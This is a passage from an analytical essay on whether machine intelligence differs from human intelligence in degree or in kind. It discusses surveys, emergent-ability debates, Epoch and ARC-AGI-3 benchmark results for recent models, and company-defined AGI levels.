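People who believed that intelligence is a matter of degree had no good way to say whether an AI system is intelligent. One complained that "there is no threshold that separates 'intelligent' from 'unintelligent'". Højer and colleagues knew of this problem but also wanted to avoid suggesting that all types of cognition belong on one scale.

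The survey answers are also old for this field. Højer and colleagues defined adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, and Astra has since done well on a test of that ability. That result might change some respondents' minds, but 62 per cent said that no adequate test of intelligence exists. Only 37 per cent supported the most popular type of test, which checks whether a system can generalise beyond its training.

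### None at all, or human-level already

Peter Denning and Ted Lewis are more sceptical than many of the respondents. In Communications of the ACM, they write that none of today's AI machines is "the slightest bit intelligent". They warn against projecting human qualities onto machines. They point out that we think of intelligent people as quick, yet a supercomputer that runs a billion times faster than a person is not intelligent. This shows that speed isn't enough for intelligence, but not what else is needed.

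They also claim their learning hierarchy shows that no machine so far has any intelligence, and suggest that human intelligence may not be computable. But they designed the hierarchy to avoid any notion of intelligence, so it can't show that every machine in it lacks intelligence. They don't say what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent.

If human intelligence is not computable, then people differ in kind from every possible program, and extra speed or memory would not remove the difference. The failures of existing programs are weak evidence that human intelligence is not computable, because those programs are a tiny sample of the ones people could write.

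Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, reach the opposite conclusion. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson explains that they don't require a system to be perfect, to master every field or to work as a human brain does. They consider three tiers of evidence:

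- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the expert level, and note that few people reach the superhuman level. Johnson also reports an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. Descartes thought no machine could pass for a person in conversation, but his test no longer separates machines from people, at least in typed exchanges.

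*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that any exact threshold for general intelligence is "inevitably arbitrary". But they think people clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't, so they reject the ubiquity claim, at least for general intelligence, and lean towards the gradation claim. Their position is consistent, but unclear cases don't show that every threshold is arbitrary. The laptop that lost its components one at a time had a real threshold, even though it was hard to locate.

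### Is behaviour enough?

Chen and colleagues argue that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. In the replies to the Daily Nous report, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that we also know that other people have human brains and probably produce their answers in roughly the way we do. He says a quick look is normally enough to identify a fruit in a grocer's shop, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations.

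Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in one case than in another, but weaker evidence can still be strong if there is enough of it. He also brings up a gigantic look-up table like Blockhead. The usual reply is that such a table would be impossibly large. Maudlin answers that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being impossibly large. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

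Another objection is that a child learns a language from far fewer words than a language model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a year. That is true, but Chollet's definition would normally rate the faster learner as more intelligent. The reply therefore works only if intelligence is skill, however a system acquired it.

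Other critics think the argument depends on shifting definitions. The philosopher Daniel Story, also in the replies, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with people, but then call it a human-centred bias to require tasks that involve a body. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), observes that they move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as if the two terms meant the same thing. A preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, argues that recent claims to have reached AGI depend on changing the term's meaning.

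Chen and colleagues say what would count as evidence of general intelligence, and language models now provide much of it. Their case is strong if general intelligence means having a wide range of human-level skills, but much weaker if it also requires learning efficiently.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If intelligence began with a distinct capacity, one might expect language models to acquire it suddenly as they grew. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported apparent cases of this. They called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the small ones. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

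In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for ten-digit answers and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If a model has the same chance of getting each digit right, and its mistakes are independent, its score is that chance multiplied by itself ten times:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
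| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

The models in the left-hand column improve by the same amount each time. But if we judge them by whole answers, they seem to learn almost nothing for a long time and then suddenly learn to add.

The same calculation could explain the three-digit sums. If the answers had four digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would mean getting about 32, 53 and 95 per cent of the digits right. The smallest model would then already have had part of the ability, since guessing gets only about 10 per cent of digits right. These figures assume that mistakes in different digits are independent, which is doubtful because one mistake in carrying can spoil several digits.

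Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a more gradual measure removes the jump for some abilities, but other researchers have questioned whether this holds in general. The stricter score is also valid, because someone adding up a bill needs every digit to be right. A system's usefulness can therefore increase suddenly even if its underlying skill grows slowly.

Even a real jump would not by itself be a difference in kind. Size alone might explain it, as with Turing's critical mass, unless growth had also produced a new arrangement inside the network. A difference in kind could also develop without a jump, if a model gradually replaced memorised sums with a rule for carrying while its score rose smoothly. Researchers could detect the rule by testing the model on numbers much longer than those in its training.

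People's surprise is an even less reliable sign of a break. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who said of such systems that "a threshold was reached", as if an alien had suddenly begun to talk to us. But ChatGPT was also the first chatbot of its kind that the public could easily use, so the sudden change may have been in how many people could see the ability.

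### One smooth curve and one abrupt curve

Recent measurements of the best models also look smooth or abrupt depending on the test. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which it set GPT-5 at 150. Some of the models that broke the record after GPT-5 were:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
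| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the record score rose by about 15 points a year, and no new record added more than about 3 points. Epoch gives an average rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, lists a later record of 174, but its figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's because it lists the original GPT-4 at 122 and Epoch's own table lists it at 126.

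ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, gives very different results. Its games are turn-based and come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

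OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely shared comparison that set this figure against Astra's 99.9 per cent, because the two come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the rise is still large. But another set of tests, the Artificial Analysis (2026) Intelligence Index, shows a much smaller change between the same two models:

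| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 47 | 53 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |

OpenAI released Sol in July 2026 and Astra about two months later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in between, so comparing only OpenAI's models may make the rise in the best ARC-AGI-3 score look more sudden than it was.

### Why neither curve settles the question

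A combined index can rise smoothly even if every ability in it appears suddenly. Suppose an index averages 50 tests, and models score 0 on each test until they gain the capacity it requires, then score 100. If they gain the 50 capacities at different times, the average rises by only 2 points at a time, and anyone who looked only at the index would miss the sudden gains.

Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Epoch takes the logarithm of this figure, which puts progress roughly on a straight line. If the horizon doubled from one hour to two, then four, then eight, the logarithm would rise by the same amount each time, although the last doubling would add four times as many hours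 as the first. Progress would look steady on a graph of the logarithm and accelerating on a graph of the hours, and both graphs would be accurate.

The sharp rise on ARC-AGI-3 might similarly come from many small improvements. Suppose success at a game required ten inferences to be right, each with the same chance. Raising that chance from about 77 to 95 per cent would raise the success rate from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize does report that the best models' performance is close to all or nothing. Once a model has worked out a game's rules, it usually takes about as few actions as a person.

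Astra's scores also vary too much with memory and settings for a jump to show that the network itself gained a new kind of capacity. Changing the harness raised its best score by 37 points without any change to the network. When ARC Prize set the reasoning effort to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter but 35.2 per cent with the standard harness. Setting it to "low" with the standard harness gave only 17.5 per cent.

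One could reply that the harness is part of the system, and that more memory can move a system into a higher class of the Chomsky hierarchy. But both harnesses let Astra keep notes, so they seem to differ in how much useful information survives from one request to the next, not in whether Astra has a memory.

Epoch's index contains one possible sign of a break. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The best score rose from 130.0 to 136.6, and progress since then has been faster than the 6 points a year gained by models without such reasoning. In theory, writing out steps lets a transformer do tasks it probably can't do in a single pass. But earlier models could also write out steps when asked, so the rise may reflect better use of a capacity they already had.

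### What happens inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues think that test scores alone cannot show that an ability is emergent, whether the scores rise smoothly or abruptly. They point out that a program that works only after somebody adds the last missing piece also improves suddenly, but nobody would call that emergent. They would reserve the word for cases in which the network has formed a new, simpler internal description that explains its success.

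OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, is one of the better candidates for an emergent capability. It was trained only on lists of moves, but researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Another study then argued that this was a large "bag of heuristics", or collection of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the network uses its representation to choose legal moves, and they conclude that even this may not be an emergent capability.

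Krakauer and colleagues say that emergent intelligence requires more than this. A system must use such simple descriptions to solve a broad range of problems, and adapt them easily to new ones. For example, physicists found that gravity weakens with the square of distance, then used the same idea for electric forces, sound and light. Krakauer and colleagues also stress how quickly people can learn from an explanation. In one experiment, people and monkeys learned two sets of associations between symbols, and developed similar patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The monkeys needed laborious training, but people could develop these patterns within minutes of having the task explained. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this kind of reorganisation in a language model.

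They wrote this a year before Astra came out, and Astra's results count against part of their case. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact notes in its own shorthand. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", gave the order in which to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. This looks like the sort of simple description they meant, and Astra used it to solve the problem. But the notes don't show how the network produced them, or whether it would recognise the same idea in a very different problem.

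Whether Astra does "more with less" also depends on what one counts. ARC Prize compared the number of actions it took with the median for people who completed each level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels. By Chollet's definition, one would also have to allow for everything Astra learned in training. If one counts energy instead, Astra very probably uses more than a person does. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while its runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, although those prices cover more than energy and each run included many games.

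### Levels that companies set

AI companies often describe progress as a series of levels. Communications of the ACM lists the five that OpenAI has used:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which help people to innovate.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

These levels describe what a company might sell, and they overlap. For example, a chatbot that helps a chemist plan an experiment is already helping someone innovate. Turning a chatbot into an agent may involve a difference in kind if the agent gains a new type of memory, but an agent that can only fill in a fixed form has not gained one.

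Google DeepMind's 2023 proposal, Levels of AGI, compares AI systems with skilled adults. A system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" from the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" from the 99th. A gain of two percentiles therefore moves a system from competent to expert if it starts at the 89th percentile, but not if it starts at the 85th.

Such cut-offs can be useful even though they are conventional. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft has first rights to use OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI says it has reached AGI. An October 2025 agreement requires an expert panel to verify that claim. The contract needs a yes-or-no answer, just as the law needs a set age of adulthood even though people don't change in kind when they reach it.

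*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, accepts that intelligence isn't one simple quantity, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue, but adds that "there are levels AI hasn't reached". It argues that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is a clear "qualitative gap" between people and chimpanzees, so a similar gap could open up between people and future machines.

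This is a reasonable warning, and it doesn't require a difference in kind, since a large enough difference of degree could be just as dangerous. But if these levels are meant to be bands, somebody has to name a task that separates them. Even a plausible candidate may not last without a proof that no enlarged version of today's systems could do it. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected the number of actions needed to solve a new game to remain a dividing line between people and AI, but Astra has since crossed it.
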